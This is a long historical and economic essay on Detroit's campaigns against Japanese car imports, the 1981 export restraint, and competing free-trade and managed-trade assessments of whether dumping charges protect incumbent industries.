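# Detroit's campaigns against Japanese car imports, and whether dumping accusations protect domestic incumbents

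## The car market, the trade laws and the order of events

In the 1970s and 1980s the United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union in the American car industry, and some American carmakers campaigned to limit imports of Japanese cars. At various times they charged that Japan subsidised the cars, that there were too many of them, and that Japanese firms were dumping them. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its price at home or, in later law, for less than its cost plus a profit. No dumping case over cars ended in duties, but Japan agreed in 1981 to hold down its exports, and Japanese firms later built factories in the United States.

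The episode bears on whether accusing a foreign rival of dumping protects an established industry, and from what. The danger may be a rival that sells at a loss to drive out competitors and then raises prices, which economists call predatory pricing. It may also be a rival with a better product, or a slump that would have cut sales even without foreign competition. The question has returned with the claim that Chinese companies are dumping AI models on the American market.

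### Detroit and the small car

For a generation after the Second World War, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, the Big Three, had the American market nearly to themselves. Their share of car sales peaked at 94.5 percent in 1955, according to *From tail fins to hybrids* (2009), a history of their decline by Klier, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. *Explaining the Relative Competitive Decline of America’s Automotive Industry* (2026), a study by the think tank ITIF that counts light trucks as well as cars, puts the share at 92 percent in 1965 and 38 percent in 2024.

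Detroit's carmakers sold mostly large cars. Gasoline was cheap, distances were long, and heavy cars came with big engines, power steering and automatic transmissions, which earned money for the maker. A small car cost about as much to build and sold for less. In 1970 American cars of intermediate size and above made up 63 percent of all sales, smaller American cars 22 percent, and imports, nearly all of them small, 15 percent. These figures come from the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade's *Auto Situation* (1980), a staff report to Congress written in the middle of the crisis.

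Detroit had already fought off small foreign cars once. Imports, led by the Volkswagen Beetle, reached 10.1 percent of the market in 1959. That autumn the Big Three responded with compacts, the Chevrolet Corvair, the Ford Falcon and the Plymouth Valiant, and by 1962 the import share had fallen to 4.9 percent. But the companies let each compact grow three to five inches longer by 1966, and by the end of the decade the cars were 250 to 600 pounds heavier than at launch. Imports came back, and in 1969 and 1970 American makers introduced a second set of small cars, including the Ford Pinto and Chevrolet Vega. According to Klier, these held back imports for about five years but did not drive them out. Foreign makers now had dealers and a reputation for quality. In the early 1970s the Japanese makes overtook Volkswagen.

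The Arab oil embargo of 1973 then briefly shifted demand toward small cars. The price of gasoline, adjusted for inflation, rose 28 percent between October 1973 and May 1974. Small cars, American and foreign together, rose from 44 percent of sales in 1973 to 53 percent in 1975. After that the real price of gasoline drifted down, and in 1976 the small-car share was back down to 48 percent. Detroit's automakers had some reason to think the taste for small cars would pass again, and the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade judged the industry "unable (or unwilling)" to believe that fuel would become expensive or scarce.

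Gasoline became expensive and scarce in 1979, after the revolution in Iran. The average price of a gallon rose from 69 cents in January to $1.05 in December, and drivers queued for it in the spring and summer. Small cars took 64 percent of sales in the first three months of 1980. Detroit's small-car plants had run at or near capacity for most of 1979, so they could not have supplied many more buyers. Nanto and Elwell (1980) pointed out in *Imported Automobiles in the United States*, a study for Congress, that all 25 models with a 1980 government rating above 30 miles per gallon were imports. Sales of American-made cars fell from 9.3 million in 1978 to 8.3 million in 1979. By late May 1980, the UAW counted more than 300,000 workers at carmakers and parts suppliers on indefinite layoff.

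### What the import share measures

The main evidence against the imports was their rising share of sales. Sources give several figures for that share, and the figures measure different things.

| Year | All imports, share of cars sold (%) | All imports, share of money spent (%) | Imports from Japan, share of cars sold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 6.1 | | |
| 1970 | 15.2 | | |
| 1973 | 15.4 | 12.6 | |
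| 1976 | 14.8 | 13.4 | |
| 1979 | 21.9 | 21.1 | 16.5 |
| 1980 | 26.7 | 25.9 (first half) | 21.3 |
| 1981 | 27.3 | | 21.8 |

The first column uses the House subcommittee's figures to 1979. Its last two entries and the Japanese figures are from Nanto (1980), *Automobiles Imported from Japan*, a briefing for Congress which Nanto updated into 1982. The money column is from Nanto and Elwell. All of these series count cars from Canada and Volkswagens built at the company's Pennsylvania factory as domestic, although the Department of Transportation still classed those Volkswagens as imports because less than 75 percent of their content was American.

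In the early 1970s, imports had a larger share of the market by number of cars than by dollars spent, because the average import was cheaper. By 1979 the two shares were nearly equal. Neither share measures the money that left the country, because about a fifth of an import's retail price went on the tariff, American transport, the dealer's markup and options fitted after landing. Nanto and Elwell estimated that roughly 16 percent of car spending went abroad in 1979. About 9 percent of the Japanese cars sold that year were "captive" imports, which Detroit's own companies bought from Japanese makers and sold under names such as Dodge and Plymouth.

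Import counts can differ between sources even for the same year and definition, so a difference of a point or two in market share means little. *The Voluntary Export Restraint (VER) Agreement* reproduces a trade-press series in which imports took 28.2 percent of the market in 1980, compared with the 26.7 percent above. That series has slightly more imports (2.47 million against 2.40 million) and a slightly smaller market (8.76 million cars against 8.97 million).

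The jump in 1980 needs more care, because a share is a ratio:

import share = imports sold ÷ (imports sold + domestic cars sold)

The import share rises when import sales grow, but also when domestic sales fall and import sales stay the same. Between the first half of 1979 and the first half of 1980, the share went from about 21 to 27 percent. Import sales grew by only 50,477 cars, while the whole market shrank by almost a million. Nanto and Elwell calculated that the share would have reached about 26 percent even if import sales had not grown at all. The increase was therefore mostly due to the shrinking market rather than a surge in Japanese cars. Imports presumably still took some sales from Detroit, since some of their buyers would otherwise have bought an American car.

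### Four ways to restrict an import

American law and practice offered the industry four remedies beyond the ordinary tariff, which on cars was below 3 percent. They differ in what a complainant has to prove.

| Remedy | Proof of unfairness? | Proof of injury? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidumping duty | Yes: sales below fair value | Yes: material injury | Treasury (Commerce Department since 1980) on dumping; ITC on injury |
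| Countervailing duty | Yes: a foreign subsidy | Since 1980, for most trading partners | The same two bodies |
| Escape clause | No | Yes: serious injury, with imports a "substantial cause" | ITC, then the President |
| Negotiated export limit | No | No | The two governments |

An antidumping duty is an extra import duty equal to the dumping margin. Investigators set a fair value for the product, usually from its price in the exporter's home market, and compare it with the export price. If the fair value of a car is $5,000 and the exporter sells it to America for $4,000, the margin is the $1,000 gap divided by the export price, or 25 percent. Investigators can find dumping without showing that the exporter meant to ruin anyone or could have raised prices later, so a finding of dumping is not a finding of predatory pricing. A countervailing duty is a similar charge that offsets a foreign government's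 subsidy.

In all these laws, injury means harm to the domestic producers of the competing product, such as lost sales, lost profits, idle plants and lost jobs. It does not take into account what buyers gain from cheaper goods. The US International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent federal agency, decides whether there is injury. Antidumping and countervailing duties require "material" injury, which the statute has defined since 1980 as harm that is "not inconsequential, immaterial, or unimportant". That is a low bar, and the unfair imports need not be the largest cause of the harm.

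The escape clause, section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, requires more injury but no wrongdoing. Earlier versions date back to the trade agreements of the 1940s, when American negotiators wanted a way out if a tariff cut led to a surge of imports. *Safeguards*, Reynolds's chapter in the ITC's history, traces how Congress loosened and tightened the clause. Under the strict version in force from 1962 to 1974, only 5 of 29 industry investigations led to relief. The 1974 law dropped the requirement that a tariff cut be behind the surge. The industry still had to show serious injury, with evidence such as idle factories, widespread unemployment, or many firms unable to earn a reasonable profit. Imports also had to be a "substantial cause" of the injury, which the Act defines as "a cause which is important and not less than any other cause".

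If a recession accounts for 40 percent of an industry's losses and imports for 35 percent, an escape-clause petition fails under the second half of that definition, even though imports have done great damage. If the same imports were dumped, 35 percent would very likely be enough for an antidumping duty. An industry that wins an escape-clause case at the ITC still depends on the President, who may grant a higher tariff, a quota or a negotiated agreement, or refuse. In an antidumping case, the duty follows from the two findings and the President has no veto. Reynolds concludes that the escape clause is notably harder to use than the laws against dumping and subsidies, which gives an industry a reason to call its foreign rivals unfair even when its real complaint is that they sell too much.

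A negotiated export limit requires no finding of any kind. The exporting country agrees to ship less to avoid something worse. In early 1981 the threat was a Senate bill for quotas on Japanese cars, which had 21 cosponsors by May. The Attorney General's office had advised in December 1980 that the President could lawfully negotiate such a limit. Japanese carmakers, however, worried that American courts might treat a joint cut in their sales as a breach of antitrust law. The Reagan administration professed free trade and did not want to be publicly associated with a quota. Nelson (1996), in *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*, describes the resulting "nonnegotiation", in which Japan kept offering to restrict exports if the administration would say by how much, and the administration kept replying that any restriction was up to Japan.

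### The order of events

- 1975: With the UAW's support, members of Congress ask the Treasury to investigate the dumping of cars from seven countries.
- 1976: The Treasury finds some dumping, halts the inquiry and seeks a settlement with the foreign companies.
- 1977: The UAW calls for import restrictions unless Japanese firms build cars in the United States.
- June and August 1980: The UAW, then Ford, petition the ITC under the escape clause.
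- November 1980: The ITC turns them down by three votes to two.
- May 1981: Japan limits its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million for the year from April.
- 1982: Honda starts the first transplant, a Japanese-owned car factory on American soil, in Marysville, Ohio.
- December 1982: The House passes a bill requiring high-volume sellers to make most of their cars locally; it dies in the Senate.
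- 1984: The export ceiling rises to 1.85 million cars.
- 1985: Washington stops asking for the limit; Japan keeps one, at 2.3 million.
- 1991: Foreign companies operate 13 vehicle assembly plants in the United States, up from one in 1979.
- 1991–92: The Big Three bring a dumping case against Japanese minivans, which ends without duties.
- 1994: Japan ends the export limit.

Only two of these episodes, the inquiry of 1975–76 and the minivan case, were based on a legal charge of dumping. They were fifteen years apart, and the measures that most shaped the market came between them. For most of the campaign, the union and its allies asked for quotas and for Japanese factories in America. Nelson suspects that even the UAW's early support for quotas and a dumping inquiry was partly a way to press Japanese firms to invest. The local-content bill made the demand explicit. By 1985, it would have required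 a company selling half a million cars a year to produce 90 percent of them locally.

These aims were different. A Japanese factory in Ohio could employ American car workers, but it did not rid Ford of a competitor. A dumping duty was poorly suited to either aim because it can be no larger than the margin that investigators find, and a small margin leaves a popular car nearly as cheap as before, whereas a quota limits imports whatever their price. Dumping charges still appealed to the industry. In the early 1990s, word leaked that it planned to file a dumping suit against every car imported from Japan, but it then backed out.

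## What the auto union and the carmakers said against Japanese imports

In January 1981, two months after the ITC turned down the UAW and Ford, the union and the carmakers put their case to Congress. The Senate Finance Committee's *Issues Relating to the Domestic Auto Industry* (1981) records the two days of hearings. Douglas Fraser, the UAW's president, was in round-the-clock talks to save Chrysler from collapse and sent a written statement. Stephen Schlossberg, the union's director of government affairs, spoke in his place. He conceded that "our whole problem is not caused by imports" and partly blamed interest rates so high that dealers could not afford to keep cars in stock.

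The union argued that while Detroit was losing money and had to replace most of its models with smaller ones, Japanese companies were winning customers who might never come back. This argument did not depend on imports having started the slump.

### Jobs and the time to retool

Fraser began his statement with the layoffs. Carmakers had kept about 200,000 workers on indefinite layoff for more than a year, and nearly 125 car and parts plants had closed in 1980. Fraser estimated that the crisis had put 825,000 people out of work, including those at steel, rubber, glass and other suppliers. He then applied research by Harvey Brenner, who had linked rises in national unemployment to rises in deaths, and concluded that about 32,000 people would die as a result. Fraser was treating a statistical association as a cause, and he included everyone who lost work in the slump, however small a part imports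 played.

Fraser made a similar calculation for the public finances. The Big Three had paid about $2.5 billion in federal income tax in 1978, and their losses in 1980 entitled them to about $3 billion in credits and refunds. Unemployment pay, welfare and lost income tax came to another $6 billion. Fraser argued that the cost of limiting imports for a while was small compared with the total of some $11 billion a year. But the cost should be compared with the part of the $11 billion that a limit would have saved, which Fraser did not estimate.

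The case for a *temporary* limit depended on when carmakers had to invest. A carmaker has to pay for new designs, dies and production lines years before the new cars earn anything. The industry planned to spend $70 to $80 billion by the middle of the decade. Small cars had made up 37 percent of American makers' sales in 1978, and the companies were working toward 70 percent for the 1983 models. Several had already cut their investment plans because of their losses. If they cut further, the new cars would arrive later, imports would take more of the market, and the losses would grow. A few years of restraint on imports would interrupt this cycle. After that, Schlossberg said, American companies should compete with Japan "head-to-head".

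Ford added that some of the damage would be hard to reverse. Will Scott, its vice president for government affairs, told the senators that 2,100 dealerships and 140 supplier plants had closed. A company that brought out a good small car in 1984 would have fewer places to sell it and fewer firms to make its parts.

Scott and a colleague, David McCammon, also disputed a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a 20 percent cut in imports would bring back only 9 percent of the laid-off workers. The office had assumed that Detroit had little room to build more small cars. McCammon said American plants could build 5 million a year and 2 million of that capacity was idle, so a limit would put people back to work rather than simply raise prices. This was a good answer to the budget office, but it was hard to reconcile with the plea for time to retool. If Detroit could already build 2 million more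 small cars than it was selling, a shortage of factories was not holding it back. Ford's new Escort was selling as fast as the company could make it, while General Motors had more than 100 days' supply of its Chevette. Scott blamed the weak sales on interest rates and an outdated belief that Japanese cars were better and more economical.

The campaigners also appealed to national security. Schlossberg reminded the committee that car factories had made weapons in the Second World War. At a June 1980 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *The Automobile Industry and World Economy* (1980), Senator Donald Riegle of Michigan had said that the country must not come to depend on foreigners for the vehicles that move its people and goods.

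### Prices, the yen and the commodity tax

The charge that Japanese companies sold cars below fair value had been the basis of the Treasury's inquiry of 1975–76. But none of the main submissions of January 1981 (Fraser's statement, Ford's statement, and the recovery plan that Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, sent to every member of Congress) accused Japan of dumping. The discussion was about costs. John Danforth, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearings, cited a Department of Transportation finding that a Japanese car in California cost $1,000 to $1,500 less than an American one, and Schlossberg accepted the figure. A company with that advantage can undercut Detroit at a profit without dumping, so to call the competition unfair, the campaigners had to explain why the advantage itself was illegitimate.

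In March 1982, Fraser told a conference at the University of Michigan that a Japanese policy of keeping the yen too low accounted for $1,000 a car, or about two-thirds of the increase in Japan's cost advantage since 1979 (Cole 1982, *Industry at the Crossroads*). A weaker yen lowers the dollar cost of a Japanese car. For example, a car that costs a million yen to build costs $5,000 when a dollar buys 200 yen, but $4,000 when a dollar buys 250. Lee Price of the UAW's research department told the same conference that costs in the two countries had been comparable three years earlier, when the yen was about 30 percent higher.

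Tong and Bures (2003), in *The Voluntary Export Restraint (VER) Agreement with Japan on Automobiles*, dismiss the exchange rate as a major cause of Detroit's trouble because the yen rose steadily against the dollar between 1970 and 1990. But that long-term trend does not show what the yen did in the three years that Fraser and Price were talking about. The charge was weaker in blaming the low yen on "policy". Fraser acknowledged that high American interest rates also had an effect, and such rates draw money into dollars and push the yen down whatever the Japanese government does.

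Another charge concerned Japan's commodity tax, a sales tax of 15 percent on cars with engines under two litres and 20 percent on larger ones. Japan did not collect the tax on exports, or refunded it, and critics called this a subsidy, though it was not necessarily one in law. On a small car worth $4,000 at the factory gate, a buyer in Tokyo would pay $600 of this tax and a buyer in Los Angeles would pay none.

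At the January hearings, Robert Hormats, the acting US Trade Representative, made a different complaint about the tax. He said it kept American cars out of Japan because their bigger engines put them in the higher band. Japan had just announced that it would raise both rates by 2.5 percentage points, after first proposing 5. Hormats warned that higher car prices in Japan would also give Japanese companies more reason to export.

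### A rival with a protected home market

The union's complaint about state support mostly concerned the past. Schlossberg said that Japan had protected its car industry "long ago, when it counted". According to Chrysler's recovery plan, Japanese companies built up capacity behind tariffs, quotas and selective taxes in the 1960s and early 1970s to supply their own country, which went from one car for every 45 people in 1965 to one for every seven in 1975. When demand at home levelled off, they used the capacity for exports. By Chrysler's count, they built 1.1 million vehicles on overtime in 1979.

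Detroit's executives also said that Japan remained closed to them. Tong and Bures quote Donald Petersen, Ford's president and later its chairman, as saying that in the 1970s and 1980s every imported car needed its own set of approvals. Ford's salesmen in Japan were supposed to sell cars door to door, but they spent days in government offices waiting for officials to return from lunch. Fraser pointed out that Japan insisted on local production when it was the buyer. Its contract for McDonnell Douglas F-15 fighters required 40 percent Japanese content.

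Like Japan, other countries restricted car imports, and the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, gave the Senate Finance Committee a list of their restrictions. Italy admitted about 2,000 Japanese cars a year. France limited them to around 3 percent of its market, and Britain to 10 or 11 percent. Brazil required 95 percent local content or charged a duty of at least 185 percent, while the American duty was 3 percent. The unions feared that cars shut out of Europe would come to America. Japan had produced 11.3 million vehicles in 1980, and Fraser expected its capacity to reach 13 million by 1982. Hormats made no recommendation on import limits, but he shared the unions' worry and asked where the additional cars would go.

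This part of the case was well documented, and it explains why an auto worker might feel that only America was following free-trade rules. It does not show that Japan was still subsidising its cars in 1980. Limiting Japanese exports would also do nothing to open Japan to American exports.

### Four different requests

Robert Dole, who chaired the full committee, complained that the industry had no common position. One company had sought relief from imports, and another had testified in the same case that imports were not the most important cause of its problems.

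| | Limit on Japanese cars | Duration | Other main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | A negotiated limit | Two or three years | A local-content law, cheaper credit, help for laid-off workers |
| Ford | A cut from about 2 million a year to 1 million | Five years, easing in the last two | Refundable investment tax credits, looser regulation |
| Chrysler | No cars built on overtime, or about 500,000 fewer a year | Two years | A $1,500 tax credit for car buyers, a freeze on new regulation |
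| General Motors | Voluntary restraint by Japan, with no figure | Not stated | Looser regulation, tax cuts, an end to energy price controls |

Ford wanted the deepest cut in Japanese imports, to a million cars, which would be about 10 percent of the American market and roughly Japan's share in Europe. Scott estimated that the cut would increase Ford's cash flow by as much as $600 million a year and bring back as many as 75,000 car workers. The refundable tax credit, which would pay cash to companies too unprofitable to owe tax, was worth considerably more than $100 million a year to Ford.

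Chrysler presented its overtime proposal as painless because no Japanese worker would lose a job. It estimated that the proposal would reduce imports by 500,000 to 600,000 vehicles. It multiplied the 1.4 million vehicles built on overtime by 40 percent, America's share of Japanese exports, which assumes that Japan exported everything it built on overtime. Pierre Gagnier, who testified for the company, gave a higher priority to getting people to buy cars. The $1,500 credit would go to anyone who traded in a pre-1976 car for a new American-built one. Chrysler expected the credit to cost $6 billion a year before savings and to add a million car sales. At $1,500 each, $6 billion pays for 4 million credits, so about three in four would have gone to people who were going to buy an American car anyway.

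General Motors, the largest and strongest of the three, said it believed in free trade and asked first for relief from federal regulation. Its vice president David Potter singled out a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts, which was to apply to full-size cars two years before it reached most imports. Potter still wanted the American government to persuade Japan to limit its car exports, and General Motors supported a Senate resolution to authorise such talks. He said that when the ITC heard the case, the company had been selling every small car it could make, so it had nothing to gain from a limit. It feared that without a voluntary limit Congress would impose a formal one, which would be harder to undo.

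All three companies also stood to gain from imports. They sold "captive" imports under their own brands, and each owned part of a Japanese carmaker, General Motors of Isuzu, Ford of Mazda's manufacturer and Chrysler of Mitsubishi Motors. Scott estimated that about half of all foreign cars in the country came from dealers who also sold American makes. While Ford was asking for protection from Toyota, it was also discussing building a small car with Toyota, and Chrysler was holding similar talks with Nissan. Toyota eventually joined with General Motors instead, to build small cars in California, and Iacocca told Congress that the partnership would raise car prices for everybody.

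### Local-content bills

The union saw the export limit as a stopgap. In the long term it wanted a law on local content, the share of a car's value that comes from domestic parts and labour. In January 1981 Fraser proposed that by 1985 any model selling more than 200,000 a year should have at least 75 percent local content. He said Toyota, Nissan, Honda and Volkswagen each already sold enough cars in America to justify a full factory. Volkswagen had started production in Pennsylvania less than two years after deciding to do so, and the North American content of its Rabbit was approaching 70 percent. Honda had announced a car plant in Ohio and Nissan a truck plant in Tennessee. Toyota had commissioned three studies of the question, and in March 1982 Fraser was still waiting for the results.

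Fraser argued that a content law was better than a permanent limit on imports because buyers would keep their choice of cars and Detroit would still have to match Japanese design and engineering. So the law would have protected American car workers but done little to protect Ford or Chrysler from Toyota. It would also have restricted the American companies, which were planning "world cars" with parts and assembly spread over several countries. General Motors meant to build its new J-car in eight countries, from Brazil to Australia. The AFL-CIO said openly that the requirement should cover domestic cars as well as imports.

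By March 1982 the House bill, H.R. 5133, had more than a hundred sponsors. Robert Hudec, a trade lawyer at the University of Minnesota, told the Michigan conference that it would violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade. The bill used quotas, under which a company that fell short of the content requirement could import only about 75 percent of its previous year's sales. It also counted Canadian production as domestic, which discriminated against every other country. Hudec added that other governments' openly imposed content rules violated the treaty too, and that many governments avoided the problem through private deals with manufacturers.

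A trade war would have been a risk for the union itself, because the UAW also represented workers who made aircraft and construction machinery. Price said these industries exported between a quarter and a half of their output. Fraser thought Japan was unlikely to retaliate, because its unemployment rate was only 2 percent and it had accepted limits in other countries without doing so. The House passed the bill that December and a second version in November 1983, but neither passed the Senate.

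### The public campaign

The lobbying had built up over two years. In June 1980, 75 senators backed a resolution calling for a policy to rescue the car industry. That December the House approved a measure authorising the President to negotiate an import limit, but the Senate ran out of time to pass it. In February 1981, Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas Democrat, introduced their quota bill, which would have limited imports of Japanese cars to 1.6 million a year for three years.

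Outside Washington, unions and dealers handed out "Buy American" bumper stickers, and Chrysler used red, white and blue in the advertising for its new K-cars. The UAW banned foreign cars from the car park at its Detroit headquarters, where a sign told owners of imports to park in Tokyo, and union locals set similar rules at their halls and plants. At rallies and fundraisers, people took sledgehammers to Japanese cars, sometimes paying for each swing. A car's brand did not always show who had built it. Mitsubishi made the Dodge Colt in Japan, and UAW members built the Volkswagen Rabbit in Pennsylvania.

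The export limit of May 1981 did not end the layoffs. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing (1980, updated into 1982), nearly 250,000 auto workers were on indefinite layoff in August 1980, about 150,000 in June 1981 and more than 250,000 by March 1982.

### The killing of Vincent Chin

On the night of 19 June 1982, Vincent Chin, a 27-year-old Chinese American draftsman, was celebrating his upcoming wedding at a strip club in Highland Park, a small city surrounded by Detroit. He got into a fight with Ronald Ebens, a supervisor at a Chrysler plant, and Ebens's stepson Michael Nitz, who had lost a job in the car industry. After the fight broke up, the two men went looking for Chin and found him outside a restaurant, where Ebens beat him on the head with a baseball bat. Chin died four days later.

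Prosecutors charged both men with second-degree murder and then accepted pleas to manslaughter. In March 1983 Judge Charles Kaufman sentenced each to three years' probation and a $3,000 fine, with no prison time. Asian Americans across the country protested the sentences. The federal government then brought civil rights charges, which required proof that the attackers had acted because of Chin's race.

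The evidence of motive came mainly from what witnesses heard in the club. A dancer, Racine Colwell, testified that Ebens told Chin that because of people like him "we're out of work". Many people took this to mean that Ebens had mistaken Chin for Japanese and blamed him for the layoffs. Ebens denied making the remark and has always said the fight had nothing to do with race. In 1984 a federal jury convicted Ebens and acquitted Nitz, and the judge sentenced Ebens to 25 years. An appeals court ordered a new trial in 1986, in part because the first jury had not heard tapes that, according to the defence, showed a lawyer coaching Chin's friends on their testimony. A second jury, in Cincinnati, acquitted Ebens in 1987. That year he settled a civil suit by agreeing to pay Chin's estate $1.5 million.

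## The case against restraint, and the later case for it

The campaign had opponents in Detroit too. William Niskanen, Ford's chief economist, called quotas on Japanese cars "immoral" and wanted the company to focus on the fuel-efficient cars buyers preferred. Ford fired him for it, according to the *Cato Journal*'s tribute to him, *Editor's Note* (2012). Fox Business' *Outspoken in Support of Free Markets* quotes a memo in which Niskanen told his bosses that doing without special favours served the same economic function as "a common commitment to refrain from stealing". He later joined President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers.

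### The free-trade verdict

The free-trade case, as economists and policy writers have made it since 1981, comes down to four premises:

1. Detroit lost sales because it had too few of the small, economical cars that buyers wanted, and its complaints about unfair trade were a cover for that failure.
2. A limit on imports raises the price of American as well as Japanese cars, so it works as a tax on buyers.
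3. When the limit is a fixed quantity, foreign sellers keep much of the extra money.
4. Companies improve when rivals threaten them, and a limit makes the threat smaller.

If all this is right, the export limit took money from American buyers, gave part of it to Detroit's rivals, and slowed Detroit's recovery.

In the Heritage Foundation's *Import Quotas* (1981), published six weeks before the limit on Japanese cars, Eugene McAllister wrote that quotas would "serve only to mask the real problem", by which he meant the recession, the shift in demand toward small cars, and Detroit's labour costs. Johnson (1992), in *A Guide to Antidumping Laws*, charged more generally that American firms use the dumping laws against foreign competitors "whether or not they are engaged in unfair trade practices".

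But McAllister also blamed Washington for Detroit's wrong-sized cars, because federal price controls on oil had kept gasoline cheap. He thought the carmakers had a case for compensation and suggested a cash payment, which would not distort prices. The charge that dumping accusations are a cover for protection also does not fit January 1981 well, since the union and the carmakers did not accuse Japan of dumping in their main submissions. The charge is also about motive, and a company can have a selfish reason for making a true accusation.

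A limit is said to tax buyers because some pay more for a scarce Toyota, while others buy a Ford or a Chevrolet, whose makers can then charge more. Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, argued that a fixed ceiling made this worse. Under a tariff, buyers can still get as many imports as they are willing to pay for, so General Motors loses customers to Toyota if it raises its prices too far. A ceiling prevents Toyota from supplying those customers. With only three large American producers, each could hold back output and raise prices with little fear that another would undercut it. Crandall thought a temporary tariff that fell over time might have cost the country less. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* adds that the burden fell hardest on thrifty buyers, who had been choosing Japanese cars because they were cheap.

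A limit on Japanese car imports can enrich Japanese carmakers. A company acting alone has little reason to sell fewer cars, because its rivals would take the customers. A quota makes all the foreign sellers cut back together, as a cartel would, and the price rises. Economists call the extra profit per unit the quota rent. In *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas*, Godek (1991) worked out how far a quota can cut imports before foreign sellers would prefer free trade.

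In Godek's invented market, the price under free trade is 10 and buyers take 20 units, 8 of them imported. A quota of about 5.5 units raises the price to about 11 and foreign profits by about a quarter, which is the most that foreign sellers can gain. They remain better off than under free trade unless the quota cuts imports by more than 61.5 percent. With straight-line supply and demand, the break-even point is

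break-even quota ÷ free-trade imports = (D + B) ÷ (2F + D + B)

For each one-unit rise in price, domestic firms supply D more units, buyers purchase B fewer, and foreign firms supply F more. In the example, D is 1.5, B is 1 and F is 2, so the answer is 2.5 ÷ 6.5, or 38.5 percent of free-trade imports.

On these numbers, even halving Japanese imports, as Ford requested, would have left the Japanese companies better off than free trade did. The numbers are not estimates for the car market, and the result depends on foreign sellers getting the import rights for free. If Washington had auctioned those rights or charged a tariff, the Treasury would have collected money that instead went to the sellers. Godek concluded that quotas can lead foreign producers to support protection. In the Cato Institute's *Rewriting Protectionist History*, Scott Lincicome notes that the 1981 ceiling limited the number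 of cars, not their total value. Japanese companies therefore had a reason to ship larger and more expensive models, which competed more directly with Detroit's.

McAllister used wages to show how a limit could weaken the pressure to improve. Over ten years, car workers' hourly pay and benefits had risen from 40 to 60 percent above the manufacturing average. Both sides in a wage negotiation hold back partly because high costs could bankrupt the company, and a quota reduces that risk. Bryan and Humpage (1984) wrote in *The Costs of a Protectionist Cure* that in capitalism, unlike in medicine, isolating the patient can bring on the disease. Crandall concluded that "it is new competition, not the restriction of competition" that would revive the industry.

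However, companies need money to respond to competition, and the carmakers said they were running out. Even Crandall acknowledged that Chrysler might have failed without the limit, in which case competition would have eliminated the company instead of improving it.

Some free traders defend the limit as the lesser evil. Solon and Gramm, in *Ronald Reagan Was No Protectionist*, recall that Reagan hated the deal and accepted it only to stop Congress from passing something more extreme. The Daily Economy's *Was Reagan a Protectionist?* quotes Reagan as writing that Japan's restraint "defused the momentum in Congress to impose quotas". But the main quota bill would have allowed only 80,000 fewer Japanese cars a year than the deal did. Still, a negotiated limit carried less risk of retaliation, as McAllister of the Heritage Foundation had pointed out.

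### The managed-trade verdict

Supporters of managed trade want governments, not just markets, to decide how much of a product crosses the border. In the 1980s they complained mainly that foreign governments subsidised and protected chosen industries, and they proposed strict quotas as the remedy. Lawrence and Litan (1987), who rejected this position, described it as a belief that the playing field was tilted against the United States.

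Wells King and Dan Vaughn later made a more ambitious claim for the 1981 limit. They wrote a case study for American Compass, a think tank whose founder, Oren Cass, still praises the limit. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Japan built the world's most efficient car industry behind trade barriers and with decades of state support, so good companies do not need an open market to grow up in.
2. In 1980 Detroit lacked the time and money to retool, and it risked bankruptcies and mass layoffs.
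3. The limit capped Japanese exports but not Japanese sales. Cars built in the United States did not count toward it, so Japanese companies had a reason to build factories there.
4. Parts production, research and design followed the assembly lines, and Japanese companies went on investing after the limit ended.
5. Detroit used the years of reduced import competition to make better cars at lower cost.
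6. Buyers paid an acceptable price, which King and Vaughn put at $5.1 billion.

King and Vaughn conclude that a government should draw a firm boundary around its market and encourage competition inside it. Their argument does not depend on Japanese companies having dumped cars. Their proposal resembles the UAW's programme of 1981, except that the union wanted a law to compel local production, while King and Vaughn think the limit on imports was incentive enough.

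Their argument is weakest on cost. They compare the $5.1 billion that buyers lost with nearly three times as much foreign investment, but that investment paid for factories that the Japanese companies owned. The gain to Americans was whatever workers, suppliers and towns earned beyond what they would have earned otherwise, which neither figure measures. The $5.1 billion also leaves out any increase in the price of American cars.

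Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, attacks King and Vaughn's argument in a Cafe Hayek post, *King and Vaughn Should Voluntarily Restrain Themselves from Writing About Trade* (2022). He says that they never ask what buyers would have done with the money, or which other industries shrank as workers and capital went into cars. By his account, free traders have always accepted that protection can prop up an industry, but deny that it can do so without harming others. He also doubts that a limit due to expire within a few years could explain a factory built to last for decades, since he thinks a company would build one only if it expected long-term profits.

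The critics concede a good deal about the factories, though. Boudreaux allows that the limit may have sped up their construction, and Lincicome of the Cato Institute says this is probably King and Vaughn's strongest argument. Crandall thought the earlier arrival of Japanese plants might prove the limit's most lasting benefit. If Detroit needed new competition, a Japanese plant in Ohio could supply it as well as imports could. The two sides disagree about how much of the investment the limit caused, what the limit cost, and who benefited, since many of the factories opened far from Detroit and without the UAW.

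### Dumping from a protected home market

Defenders of dumping law make a narrower argument, which concerns cheap exports from closed markets rather than imports in general. The trade lawyer Howell (1997), in *Dumping*, gives it at length:

1. A foreign company sells at home behind import barriers and with little competition, so it can charge a high price there.
2. It runs its factories at full capacity and sells the surplus cheaply abroad, without pulling down the price at home.
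3. Full factories lower its cost per unit. Its rivals in the open market lose sales, and their half-empty factories raise their cost per unit.
4. Companies then invest more in the protected market, where returns are higher and safer, and less in the open one.
5. A less efficient company can therefore outlast a more efficient one.

Suppose two car plants can each build 100,000 cars a year, with fixed costs of $200 million each. Materials and labour come to $3,000 a car at the better plant and $3,500 at the worse one. When both run full, a car costs $5,000 to build at the better plant and $5,500 at the worse one. If the better plant runs half full, its fixed costs rise to $4,000 a car and its total cost to $7,000, so the worse plant, running full, can undercut it and still cover its own costs.

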